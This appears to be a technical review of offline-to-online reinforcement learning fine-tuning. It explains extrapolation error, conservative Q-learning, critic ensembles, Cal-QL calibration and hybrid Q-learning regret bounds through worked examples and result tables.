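Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found extrapolation error in Atari games too, using 10 million transitions from one partly trained policy. Many of the methods they tested performed worse than that policy. An earlier study by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues had found that standard methods did about as well as an agent trained by interaction, but it used 50 million steps from an agent's whole training history. That dataset was larger and more varied, and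 the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the simultaneous experiment on 57 Atari games. An active agent played, and a passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order. The passive agents generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the highest-valued action differed between the two agents in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values.

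"The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests the role of bootstrapping by training the passive agent towards the active agent's targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent's performance improved only slightly. The paper concludes that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

Another experiment started with two identical copies of a trained agent. One copy stopped learning and only collected data. The other kept training on that data, and its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though the data came from the policy it had started with. Its performance also collapsed when training used the actual returns as targets, without bootstrapping.

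These results complicate the corridor account, because an agent can also fail without an error spreading upstream through bootstrapping. If a rarely tried action looks even slightly better than the usual one, the agent takes it and ends up in states for which it has little data. Protecting the upstream values from error would not prevent this.

The results may not transfer fully to actor-critic agents. The Atari agents nearly always take the action with the highest estimated value, so a small change in the estimates can change their behaviour immediately, whereas a separate actor changes more gradually.

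### A bound on the damage

Errors at unfamiliar actions cannot enter a target if the policy is not allowed to choose those actions. But such a rule may also exclude good actions. Kumar and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training may use when it computes targets. If the Bellman error never exceeds $\delta(s,a)$, then

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}\big[|V^{\pi_k}(s)-V^*(s)|\big] \le \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta(s,a)]\big]+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\Big].$$

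The left side is the average gap, over starting states, between the value $V^{\pi_k}$ of the learned policy and the best possible value $V^*$. On the right, $\mu$ is the distribution of the logged data, and two quantities depend on the choice of $\Pi$:

- $C(\Pi)$ is a concentrability coefficient that compares the states policies in $\Pi$ can visit with those in the log. It equals 1 if $\Pi$ contains only the single policy that produced the log.
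- $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the cost of excluding policies. It is the most that the restriction can lower a target, supposing that all the values used to compute it are correct.

Suppose $\Pi$ allows only logged actions in the corridor. The wrong estimate for $b$ then never enters a target, and excluding $b$ loses no value because $b$ is worthless. If $b$ were worth 2, the correct target in the second state would be 1.8, the restriction would lower it to 0.9, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ would be 0.9. Allowing $b$ avoids this loss but lets the network's estimate for $b$ enter the targets, whether or not it is correct.

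Kumar and colleagues show this trade-off on a small grid. The agent has to go from the top left corner to the bottom left, but the logged policy heads for the bottom right with a little random exploration. When training could use any action, large errors spread from rarely visited cells into well-covered ones. When it could use only the logged policy, fewer errors spread, but the values described a policy that goes to the wrong corner. The best compromise allowed only actions that the logged policy takes with at least a minimum probability.

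The bound is too loose to predict performance. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front is 9,900, so a Bellman error of 0.001 gives a bound of 9.9 even when $C(\Pi)$ is 1, which is uninformative for a task whose returns lie between 0 and 1. The proof in the appendix has an additional factor of 2 in the first term, making the bound even looser. The bound does show what a remedy has to balance, whether the remedy constrains the policy directly or uses pessimistic training to make unfamiliar actions less attractive.

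### Does interaction correct the error?

Once fine-tuning begins, the agent can try $b$, and one trial is enough to provide the missing transition. If each update replaced an estimate with its target, three updates in the right order would correct the corridor's value estimates. The estimate for $b$ would fall to 0, then the second state's value to 0.9, and then the first state's to 0.81.

In practice, an update moves an estimate only part of the way to its target. Suppose each update closes 10% of the gap, and each round of training updates every action once, including $b$ from the recorded trial.

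| Rounds after trying $b$ | Estimate for $b$ in the third state | Estimate for $a$ in the second state | Estimate for $a$ in the first state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.53 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| 47 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Correct value | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The agent would still choose $b$ in the third state until the seventh round, when the estimate for $b$ stops being higher than the estimate for $a$. By then the first state's value has hardly changed. It takes 47 rounds to come within 0.05 of the correct value, because the correction, like the error, moves back only one state at a time.

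Meanwhile the policy may change in other states. Suppose the first state has another logged action, $c$, which is correctly estimated to be worth 1, while $a$ is worth only 0.81. The estimate for $a$ stays above 1 for the first 30 rounds, and every actor update during that time makes $a$ more likely. An agent that started out taking $c$ may therefore switch to $a$ because of an error two states away, even though it has already tried $b$ and found it worthless.

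The agent also has to reach the third state before it can try $b$. If another route has a higher estimate, the agent may never get there, while logged transitions keep passing the estimate for $b$ back to earlier states. Voelcker and colleagues describe this gap in replay buffers. A buffer can cover both an old policy and a new one well but lack the new policy's action in a state that only the old policy visited, even though training uses the estimate for that action.

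*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) argues that even frequent visits to a state may not correct its estimated value. If the target is an actual reward, trying an overestimated action moves its estimate towards the truth, an effect the paper calls *corrective feedback*. But if the target includes another wrong estimate, repeating the action only moves its value towards that wrong target.

One example is a tree with seven states, where each episode starts at the top and ends at one of four states at the bottom. Every episode updates the top state's value, but each bottom state appears in only some episodes. Training therefore repeatedly updates that value towards bottom values that are still wrong. Because the states share parameters, these updates can also make correct values inaccurate.

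In small test environments, they found long periods in which errors tended to increase at the states the policy visited most, even though the algorithm had access to every possible transition. They also proved that, in some tasks with $2^H$ states, the number of training rounds grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^{-H}$. This growth depends heavily on the discount factor. For $H = 100$, $\gamma^{-H}$ is about 38,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$, but only 2.7 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

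Other evidence suggests that a moderate amount of interaction helps a lot. When Ostrovski and colleagues took 10–20% of the passive agent's training data from its own games, the gap to the active agent shrank substantially. With half the data from its own games, the gap disappeared. However, these agents were learning throughout, so the result does not show whether a good starting policy would stay good through the first updates.

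Voelcker and colleagues measured how well interaction corrects a critic during training. They trained an actor-critic agent, with common safeguards against overestimation, to make a simulated dog walk. They set aside 5% of the agent's transitions, reset the simulator to their states, and let the current policy act there. The critic's errors were larger for these new actions than for the actions in the set-aside transitions.

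The overestimation also grew with the *update-to-data ratio*, the number of training updates per environment step, which was tested at 1, 8 and 16. A higher ratio means the critic and actor go through more updates before new data arrive. The values did not diverge completely, because the agent kept adding data to its buffer, but the effects of severe early overestimates faded slowly.

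## Estimates that are too high, and pessimistic pretraining

During pretraining, every bootstrapped target uses a next state from the log. As Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, training therefore never uses the critic's output in a state outside the log. The critic can be badly wrong about such states without harming pretraining. Its errors start to matter when the agent reaches such a state during fine-tuning, because the target for the new transition then contains the wrong value.

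*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) illustrates this with a two-state example. In the first state, the logged action is the best choice. Another action leads to a second state, which the log does not contain and where the network happens to overestimate the value of an action. The pretrained agent behaves correctly until it explores the action that leads to the second state.

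For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let the logged action be correctly valued at 0.9. The other action leads to a new state and is worthless, but the network values it at 0.5. The network also values an equally worthless action in the new state at 3. The agent tries both worthless actions once. If each round of training then moves both estimates 10% of the way to their targets, the estimate for the action that leads to the new state rises above 0.9 in the third round, peaks at about 1.25 and stays above 0.9 until the eighteenth. During that time the agent prefers this action to the logged one, and from the new state it can reach states even further from the logged data.

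Wang and colleagues also looked for this drift in trained agents. They pretrained policies with InAC, an offline method that avoids bootstrapping from unfamiliar actions, and then fine-tuned them with SAC. After 10,000 steps, performance had generally dropped, and in logged states the policies had shifted towards actions that the pretrained critic scored higher than the pretrained policy's own choices. Agents that continued training with InAC generally did not shift this way. The drop in performance suggests that the critic overestimated many of the actions SAC favoured, although a high score alone does not prove it.

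### Conservative Q-learning

CQL tries to prevent overestimation through *pessimism*: it trains the critic to give unfamiliar actions deliberately low values. It adds two terms to the TD loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big[\big(r + \gamma Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\beta}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

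All the states come from the log. The behaviour policy is $\pi_\beta$, and $\mu$ is a distribution over actions that the current policy favours.

- The first term is the usual squared TD error on logged transitions.
- The term with $\mu$ lowers the values of the policy's actions, because training minimises the loss.
- The term with $\pi_\beta$ has a minus sign, so it raises the values of the logged actions.

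The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy chooses each action exactly as often as it appears in the log, the last two terms cancel.

With a table of values, one round of training gives

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $y(s,a)$ is the average target. In the earlier can example, the operators pushed the can sideways 5% of the time and the new policy does so 90% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the value of the push ends up 0.17 below its target, and the value of the operators' usual move 0.009 above. These changes average zero over the operators' choices and −0.15 over the new policy's choices.

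Bootstrapping spreads the reductions just as it spreads errors. If every state had this mismatch and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the policy's estimated value would be about 15 too low. A strong penalty can therefore make value estimates far too low.

The formula assumes that the log contains every action. In a table, a missing action has no TD loss to stop its value from falling. The usual implementation replaces the average over $\mu$ with $\log \sum_a \exp Q_\theta(s,a)$, a smooth version of the maximum, which puts most of the downward pressure on the highest values. If one action has a value of 5 and two others have a value of 1, the first receives about 96% of the pressure. As a value drops below the others, the pressure on it weakens.

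Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy in each logged state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high, because of the term that raises the estimates for logged actions. Without that term, the estimate for every action would be a lower bound, but the estimates would often be much lower. The proofs cover tabular, linear and some non-linear estimates, but not deep networks in general.

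They tested the result on three logs from Hopper, the one-legged robot. The table gives the learned policy's estimated value minus its actual discounted return. BEAR is an earlier method that constrains the policy but does not penalise the values.

| Hopper log | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest estimate of 20 ordinary critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained and expert policies | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
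| Mixed policies | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Half-trained policy | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |

Even the lowest of 20 ordinary estimates was far too high, so taking the minimum of several critics did not replace the penalty here.

The critic's ranking of actions also matters for fine-tuning, because the actor is trained to choose the actions the critic ranks highest. Kumar and colleagues compared the critic's value for each logged action with its highest value for random actions in the same state. On expert Hopper data, BEAR's critic gave the best random action a higher value than the logged one, the gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. CQL's critic generally gave the logged action the higher value. A critic trained with a constrained policy can therefore still rank actions wrongly, and the actor may learn to choose the wrong ones if fine-tuning removes the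 constraint.

### Why pessimism carries over, and why it fades

CQL applies its penalty only in logged states, but Lee and colleagues argue that the pessimism extends to nearby states. Early in fine-tuning, most new states differ only slightly from logged ones, and the network tends to give similar values to similar inputs. If it gives a low value to dragging the can from one spot, it will probably also give a low value to dragging it from a centimetre away. The actor's first updates are therefore unlikely to move it off the logged path.

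The pessimism fades because fine-tuning uses ordinary SAC updates without the penalty. New rewards can then gradually correct the values of underestimated actions, but the agent must first try those actions, and their low estimates make that less likely.

### The same policy with two different critics

Lee and colleagues tested whether the critic's pessimism protects a good policy. They trained a policy and a pessimistic critic with CQL on HalfCheetah data. They then trained a second critic for the same policy from scratch, using fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which estimates a fixed policy's values by ordinary bootstrapping without a penalty. Finally, they used SAC to fine-tune the original policy once with each critic, with the same replay scheme.

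The results were similar with random logs, which leave few actions unfamiliar, but differed sharply with logs from a half-trained policy and an expert. In that case, the agent with the ordinary critic lost its good starting policy, and its average return fell to zero at one point.

The experiment rules out a difference in starting policies, but it does not completely isolate the effect of pessimism. CQL had trained the policy to score well under the pessimistic critic but not under the FQE critic. Even two equally accurate critics can rank actions differently, so the first updates under the FQE critic could change the policy more than updates under the pessimistic critic would.

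To test whether early pessimism limits later learning, Lee and colleagues ran a longer experiment of a million steps on four HalfCheetah datasets, with ensembles of both kinds of critic. Final returns were roughly similar, except on random data, where the pessimistic version did noticeably better. The ordinary version's returns again dropped early on two of the datasets. The pessimistic agents reached a return of about 15,000 after pretraining on random data but only 12,000 after pretraining on data from a half-trained policy. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to the variety of the data rather than to pessimism, since the ordinary critics showed no general advantage.

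### An ensemble of pessimistic agents

A single CQL critic can still overrate some unfamiliar actions. Lee and colleagues therefore pretrain $N$ CQL agents independently on the same log and combine them before fine-tuning. The combined critic averages their values:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,a).$$

If one of five critics gives a bad action a value of 2 and the others give it −0.5, the average is 0. Averaging works only if the critics make different mistakes, because it does not remove an error they all share.

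Each agent's policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i(s)$. The combined policy is also normal, with

$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i(s), \qquad \sigma^2(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(\sigma_i^2(s) + \mu_i^2(s)\big) - \mu^2(s).$$

For example, two agents might prefer motion commands of 0.2 and 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The combined policy has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so it explores more where the agents disagree. But 0.4 may be a command that neither agent would normally choose. If the two commands steer the arm left and right around an obstacle, their average may steer it into the obstacle.

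One test of the critics used states that the agent visited during fine-tuning and compared the action it took with 50 random actions. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen state-action pair from the agent had a higher Q-value than a randomly chosen pair with a random action, so 50% means no separation and 100% means perfect separation. On the narrow datasets that combine half-trained and expert behaviour, the ensemble separated the two groups better than a single critic did.

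The test shows that the ensemble ranks random actions lower, but not that its values are accurate. Random actions are also easier to recognise than the small departures an actor is likely to make first.

Performance on the simulated walking and running tasks improved as the ensemble grew from 1 to 2 to 5 agents. Lee and colleagues stopped at 5 because a simple implementation with $N$ agents takes $N$ times as long to train and run.

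They also tested the method with an ensemble of four agents on three robot-arm tasks with camera images and sparse rewards. Some individual agents moved sensibly but never earned a reward, while the ensemble was more likely to succeed often enough to learn. It still needed about 200 episodes to recover its initial score. In most of these tests, good results also depended on the accompanying replay scheme, which favours logged transitions that resemble the agent's current behaviour.

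### The cost of keeping the penalty

Pessimism also lowers the values of good actions that the agent has just discovered. Suppose the agent finds a better grasp during fine-tuning. The grasp makes up 5% of the buffer, and the policy now assigns it a probability of 90%. With the CQL penalty still on, the grasp's value would be $17\alpha$ below its target, the same reduction as for the sideways push.

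When Lee and colleagues kept the penalty during fine-tuning on HalfCheetah, the agent failed to improve because it hardly explored. Removing the penalty sometimes made the start of fine-tuning less stable on narrow datasets. Lee and colleagues suggest more conservative methods for applications where safety matters much more than speed.

Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the 32 settings where the pretrained policy clearly outperformed its dataset. They compared agents that kept the restrictions from pretraining with agents that first collected 5,000 steps of data with the pretrained policy and then learned without restrictions. Keeping the restrictions reduced the early drop in performance but limited later improvement. The agents without restrictions did better in 27 settings, and the restricted agents did better only when the starting policy was already close to optimal. The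 restrictions included limits on the policy as well as pessimistic values, so the result is not specific to CQL.

### How well the 2021 findings hold up

Later work supports the 2021 diagnosis but casts doubt on how much protection pessimism gives. Wang and colleagues stress that methods such as CQL are conservative only for states in the dataset. An agent that moves far enough from these states can still find actions whose value it overestimates.

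They tested three kinds of protection on near-optimal policies. One method kept a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, another penalised changes to the policy, and a third pretrained ten CQL critics before switching to SAC. Performance dropped with each method in at least one of two environments. The third method resembles Lee and colleagues' approach but follows a different method from 2023, so the test is not a direct replication of their work.

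Ensemble size also had a less consistent effect than in Lee and colleagues' 2021 study. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned InAC policies with up to ten critics, using either the lowest or the median estimate in each target. With the lowest estimate, ten critics helped on Hopper, but on HalfCheetah and a simulated walker, performance fell quickly and did not recover within 700,000 steps. With the median, which is closer to Lee and colleagues' average, more critics sped up learning but did not reduce the early drop. Agents generally did better when their estimates were closer to the actual returns, so lowering the estimates helped only when they were too high.

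Whether value estimates are usually too high or too low now depends mostly on the pretraining method. In purely offline training, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats overestimation of unfamiliar actions as the central problem. Recent studies of critics that are fine-tuned after pessimistic pretraining more often report underestimation. None of these studies counts both errors across a common set of methods, so how often each occurs has not been measured.

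In *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a pessimistically pretrained HalfCheetah critic still gave low values to unfamiliar state-action pairs after 500,000 steps of fine-tuning. This conflicts with the idea that pessimism soon fades. But they compared these values with those of a fully trained SAC agent, so even correct values for a weaker policy could look too low.

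*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* also reports that reused critics' value estimates stayed low and had larger errors than those of newly initialised critics. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines conservative training with targets that span several logged steps, partly to make the estimates less pessimistic.

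## Estimates that are too low, and calibrated pretraining

Pessimistic pretraining protects a good policy by giving unfamiliar actions lower values than the policy's own actions. It often lowers the values of the policy's own actions too, and then the protection may last only until the agent tries something else. Once the agent has tried a mediocre new action, the estimate for that action reflects real rewards. The estimate for the policy's usual action may still be far too low, so the worse action looks better. Nakamoto and colleagues described this failure in 2023.

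### A mediocre action that looks good

In the third state of the earlier corridor, the logged action $a$ ends the episode with a reward of 1. Suppose that pessimistic pretraining has left its estimate at 0.2. Another action, $d$, is missing from the log. It ends the episode with a reward of 0.5, and its estimate is 0.1. The critic ranks the two actions correctly, so the pretrained agent takes $a$ and earns 1. If each update replaces an estimate with its target, fine-tuning may then go as follows:

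1. The agent tries $d$ while exploring and receives 0.5.
2. An update on this transition raises the estimate for $d$ from 0.1 to 0.5.
3. Since 0.5 is higher than 0.2, the actor learns to take $d$, and the agent's return falls by half.
4. Eventually a training batch includes a transition with $a$. The estimate for $a$ rises to 1, and the actor learns to take $a$ again.

One update is enough to recover here, because the target for $a$ is an observed reward. In the second state, the target for $a$ is 0.9 times the estimate for the action that the policy takes in the third state, so it is 0.18 at first and 0.45 after the policy switches to $d$. It reaches the correct 0.9 only after training corrects the estimate for $a$ in the third state. In a task with hundreds of steps, the correction has to pass back through many states, and in the meantime the agent collects data with a worse policy.

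If every value estimate in a state is too low by the same amount, the ranking of the actions is still correct and the error does not change the actor. *OGPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot policies, similarly treats an error shared by all values as less serious than a wrong difference between actions. However, interaction corrects the estimates for some actions before others, which can make the ranking wrong.

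Now suppose the log also contains failures. In one episode out of five, the agent took the worthless action $b$ in the third state, so the behaviour policy's average return from there is 0.8. If pretraining keeps the estimate for $a$ at 0.8 or higher, trying $d$ no longer changes the policy, because 0.5 is lower than 0.8. The estimate for $a$ may still be 0.2 too low. An action worth 0.9 could therefore displace $a$ for a while, but this would lower the return by only 0.1 per episode.

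### The jump in values when fine-tuning begins

The first evidence for this account comes from the simulated pick-and-place task on which CQL lost its initial performance. Nakamoto and colleagues tracked the average Q-value of the logged data through 50,000 steps of pretraining and then through fine-tuning. At the end of pretraining, the average was far below the true value. When fine-tuning began, the average jumped and the success rate fell. Performance recovered while the Q-values moved to the correct scale.

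The timing is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it. Any critic that learns from new data changes its values while the policy is changing, and one cannot tell from an average over the log which action the critic ranks highest in each state. A better test is to correct the scale of the values during pretraining, without changing the rest of the method, and see whether the drop disappears.

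### What calibration means

Nakamoto and colleagues call a Q-function *calibrated* with respect to a reference policy if, in every state $s$ of the dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; V^{\text{ref}}(s).$$

The left side is the estimated value of the learned policy $\pi$. The right side, $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$, is the true expected return of the reference policy from state $s$. The definition sets only a lower limit, so a calibrated estimate need not be accurate. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term differently, for a correction applied after training to value estimates that are informative but wrongly scaled.

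Pessimism adds an upper limit, since the estimate should not exceed the learned policy's true value $V^\pi(s)$. The aim is then

$$V^{\text{ref}}(s) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big] \;\le\; V^\pi(s).$$

Both limits can hold only where the learned policy is at least as good as the reference. This is not guaranteed when the reference is the behaviour policy. Li and colleagues found that pretraining often produces a policy worse than the average of its dataset. A calibrated estimate for such a policy must be too high in at least some states.

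### Cal-QL's one-line change

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) modifies CQL's penalty, which lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of logged actions. The new penalty is

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q_\theta(s,a),\,V^{\text{ref}}(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. The maximum is the only difference from CQL.

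With a reference value of 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is above the floor, so the penalty lowers it as before. At an estimate of 0.7, the maximum is 0.8 and small changes to the network's parameters don't change it, so the penalty stops lowering the estimate. The penalty doesn't raise the estimate either; only the TD loss and the term for logged actions can do that.

With a table of values and a large enough $\alpha$, the estimates end up at or above the reference values. When $Q$ is a neural network, Nakamoto and colleagues do not claim this for every state-action pair, but they found that it held on average over the states in the dataset. Their published code lowers the values of both actions drawn from the policy and actions chosen at random. It applies the maximum only to the policy's actions, so the values of the random actions have no lower bound.

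### A reference value without bootstrapping

The behaviour policy is a convenient reference because the log records the rewards it received. For each logged transition, one can sum the discounted rewards from that step to the end of the episode. This sum uses only observed rewards, so errors in value estimates cannot affect it.

But a single observed return is a noisy estimate of an average. In the third state of the corridor, four out of five logged episodes would give a floor of 1 and the fifth would give a floor of 0, instead of 0.8 every time. If the estimate were 0.5, the penalty would then act on only one in five of these transitions. A network trained to predict the observed returns would smooth out this noise. Nakamoto and colleagues tried such a network on the Kitchen tasks, and performance hardly changed.

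Observed returns are incomplete if the log ends before the episode does. This affects the D4RL locomotion tasks, where the robot keeps running. For these tasks, Nakamoto and colleagues trained a separate Q-function with SARSA, a TD method whose target uses the next action in the log. The reference value then depends on bootstrapping, but only from the values of logged actions.

### Results on eleven tasks

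Nakamoto and colleagues compared Cal-QL with nine other methods. One was implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that avoids evaluating unfamiliar actions. Another pretrained with CQL, then dropped the penalty and continued with SAC. The four methods in the table kept logged transitions in their training batches during fine-tuning. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest possible return, and each cell gives the average before and after fine-tuning.

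| Tasks | Cal-QL | CQL | IQL | CQL, then SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (4) | 47 → 95 | 47 → 90 | 56 → 74 | 47 → 49 |
| Kitchen (3) | 42 → 76 | 47 → 53 | 48 → 53 | 50 → 2 |
| Adroit (3) | 39 → 96 | 28 → 57 | 45 → 75 | 26 → 25 |
| Pick-and-place from images (1) | 49 → 99 | 50 → 97 | 49 → 81 | 42 → 41 |
| All 11 | 44 → 90 | 42 → 71 | 50 → 69 | 42 → 29 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of the tasks. Its advantage over CQL varied a lot, and CQL did just as well on the two medium-sized mazes. On Adroit's pen task, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 during fine-tuning while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99, so calibration seems to have improved the starting policy there as well as the fine-tuning.

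*Regret* measures the total shortfall from the best possible return over the whole of fine-tuning, so it includes losses that the final score leaves out. On a scale where 1 is the worst result, the average regret was 0.22 for Cal-QL, 0.38 for IQL, 0.41 for CQL and 0.69 for CQL followed by SAC. On the pick-and-place task, where the jump in values first appeared, CQL's final score was only two points lower than Cal-QL's, but its temporary drop in performance raised its regret to 0.15, against 0.11 for Cal-QL.

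Dropping the penalty failed on only some tasks. On the two medium mazes, the agent that switched to SAC reached 98, the same as CQL, but on the Kitchen tasks it ended at 6 or lower. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that HalfCheetah agents needed to drop the penalty to improve. Whether an agent can do without the penalty evidently depends on the task and the details of the online method.

On 15 locomotion datasets, calibration did not help. Cal-QL improved from 60 to 90 on average, while CQL improved from 66 to 96 and had lower regret. IQL reached only 65.

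### Why narrow datasets gain most

Nakamoto and colleagues also used the medium maze to test the scale explanation more directly. They replaced the standard log, which contains walks between many different points, with a narrow one in which a scripted controller always walked from the same start to the same goal. They recorded how often the floor was active, meaning that the reference value was higher than the network's estimate.

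With the varied log, Cal-QL's floor was almost never active, and CQL and Cal-QL performed alike. With the narrow log, CQL's values were much too low after pretraining. When fine-tuning began, performance fell as the values rose, and the agent never recovered. Cal-QL's floor was active for many more transitions, and its performance did not drop. The results come from a single maze, but there, changing the scale of the values prevented the failure.

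Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the low values on narrow data to approximation errors in the network. If the log contains nearly the same motion every time, the penalty lowers the values of slightly different motions, and this probably lowers the value of the logged motion somewhat too. A varied log contains rewards for more of these motions, which keeps their values closer to the truth.

A narrow log also tends to come from a competent operator or controller, which makes the floor high enough to be useful. If the behaviour policy had moved at random and earned 0.05 on average, the floor would have been too low to stop the agent in the corridor from switching to $d$.

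### Splitting the regret

Nakamoto and colleagues explain the need for both limits by splitting the regret into two parts. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in round $k$ of fine-tuning, $Q_k$ the Q-function it maximises, and $s_0$ the starting state. Adding and subtracting the highest estimated value gives

$$\text{Reg}(K) = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_0)-\max_a Q_k(s_0,a)\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q_k(s_0,a)-V^{\pi_k}(s_0)\big]}_{\text{overestimation}}.$$

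The first sum is large when the estimates are far below the best possible value $V^*$, and the second is large when they are far above the policy's actual return. The corridor examples, starting from the third state, show how the two sums combine in a single round.

| Situation | Highest estimate | Actual return | Miscalibration | Overestimation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ overestimated | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
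| $a$ too low, $d$ not yet tried | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| $a$ too low, $d$ tried | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $a$ at the floor of 0.8, $d$ tried | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Before the agent tries $d$, the low estimate does no harm because the miscalibration and overestimation parts cancel. They stop cancelling when the policy changes. Pessimism keeps the overestimation part small, and the floor limits the miscalibration part to $V^* - V^{\text{ref}}$ per round, which is 0.2 in this example.

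### Hybrid Q-learning

The split and most of the proof technique come from Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, who analysed an agent that uses logs and interaction together but has no pessimism and no calibration. Their algorithm, Hybrid Q-learning or Hy-Q, repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts greedily, always taking the action with the highest current estimate, and collects a new transition for each time step of the task.
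2. It adds these transitions to all the earlier ones and to the log.
3. It refits the whole Q-function to the combined data, working backwards from the last time step to the first.

The algorithm includes no exploration bonus. If the Q-function has small Bellman errors both on the log and on the states its own greedy policy visits, that policy is at least as good as any policy the log covers. Large errors on the states it visits mean that the agent has reached new states and the next fit will improve.

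An example with three states shows what the interaction adds. From state A, one action leads to B, where every action earns 1, and the other leads to C, where only one of two actions earns 1. The log covers A and B but not C, so it covers an optimal policy. But both routes have a best value of 1, so an agent trained only on the log may go to C and then pick the wrong action. With a few visits to C, the agent can learn which action earns 1.

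On the video game Montezuma's Revenge, with 100,000 logged transitions, Hy-Q learned nearly ten times as fast as a method designed for exploration, while CQL failed completely. Hy-Q did much worse in tests by Nakamoto and colleagues. Their version, run without pretraining, scored 99 on one Adroit task and 88 on another but close to zero on most of the rest, for an average of 24.

### The two regret bounds

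Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the largest possible return, Song and colleagues prove that Hy-Q's regret after $K$ rounds is at most of order

$$C\,H\sqrt{d\,K\log|\mathcal{F}|}.$$

$H$ is the number of steps per episode, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of Q-functions the agent can represent. The *bilinear rank* $d$ limits the number of independent ways these functions can be wrong under different policies. The *transfer coefficient* $C$ compares the average Bellman error along the best policy's path with the typical error on the log, for the worst-case Q-function. It can be finite even where the concentrability coefficient is infinite, because small errors on the log can imply small errors along that path even when the log doesn't contain every state.

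Nakamoto and colleagues give an informal bound for Cal-QL:

$$\min\Big\{C^{\text{ref}} H\sqrt{d\,K\log|\mathcal{F}|},\;\; K\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_0)-V^{\text{ref}}(s_0)\big] + H\sqrt{d_{\text{ref}}\,K\log|\mathcal{F}|}\Big\}.$$

The first expression is Hy-Q's bound with $C$ replaced by $C^{\text{ref}}$, which is computed over only calibrated Q-functions and so is never larger than $C$. The second grows in proportion to $K$, but slowly if the reference policy is nearly optimal.

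Suppose the first expression is $10\sqrt{K}$ and the second is $0.2K + 2\sqrt{K}$. After 100 rounds, the first is 100 and the second is 40, and after 1,600 rounds both are 400. A good reference policy would therefore tighten the guarantee early in fine-tuning, but the advantage would later disappear.

The written proof supports a weaker statement than the formula. It derives the first expression for runs in which the floor is rarely active and the second for all other runs, so it guarantees only the larger of the two.

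Both analyses rest on strong assumptions:

- The set of Q-functions contains the correct one. It also contains the exact target computed from any of its members, a condition known as *Bellman completeness*.
- The bilinear rank is small, and the log covers at least one good policy.
- The agent can find the best fit to the data in every round.
- The log remains in use throughout, with about as many samples as the agent collects online.

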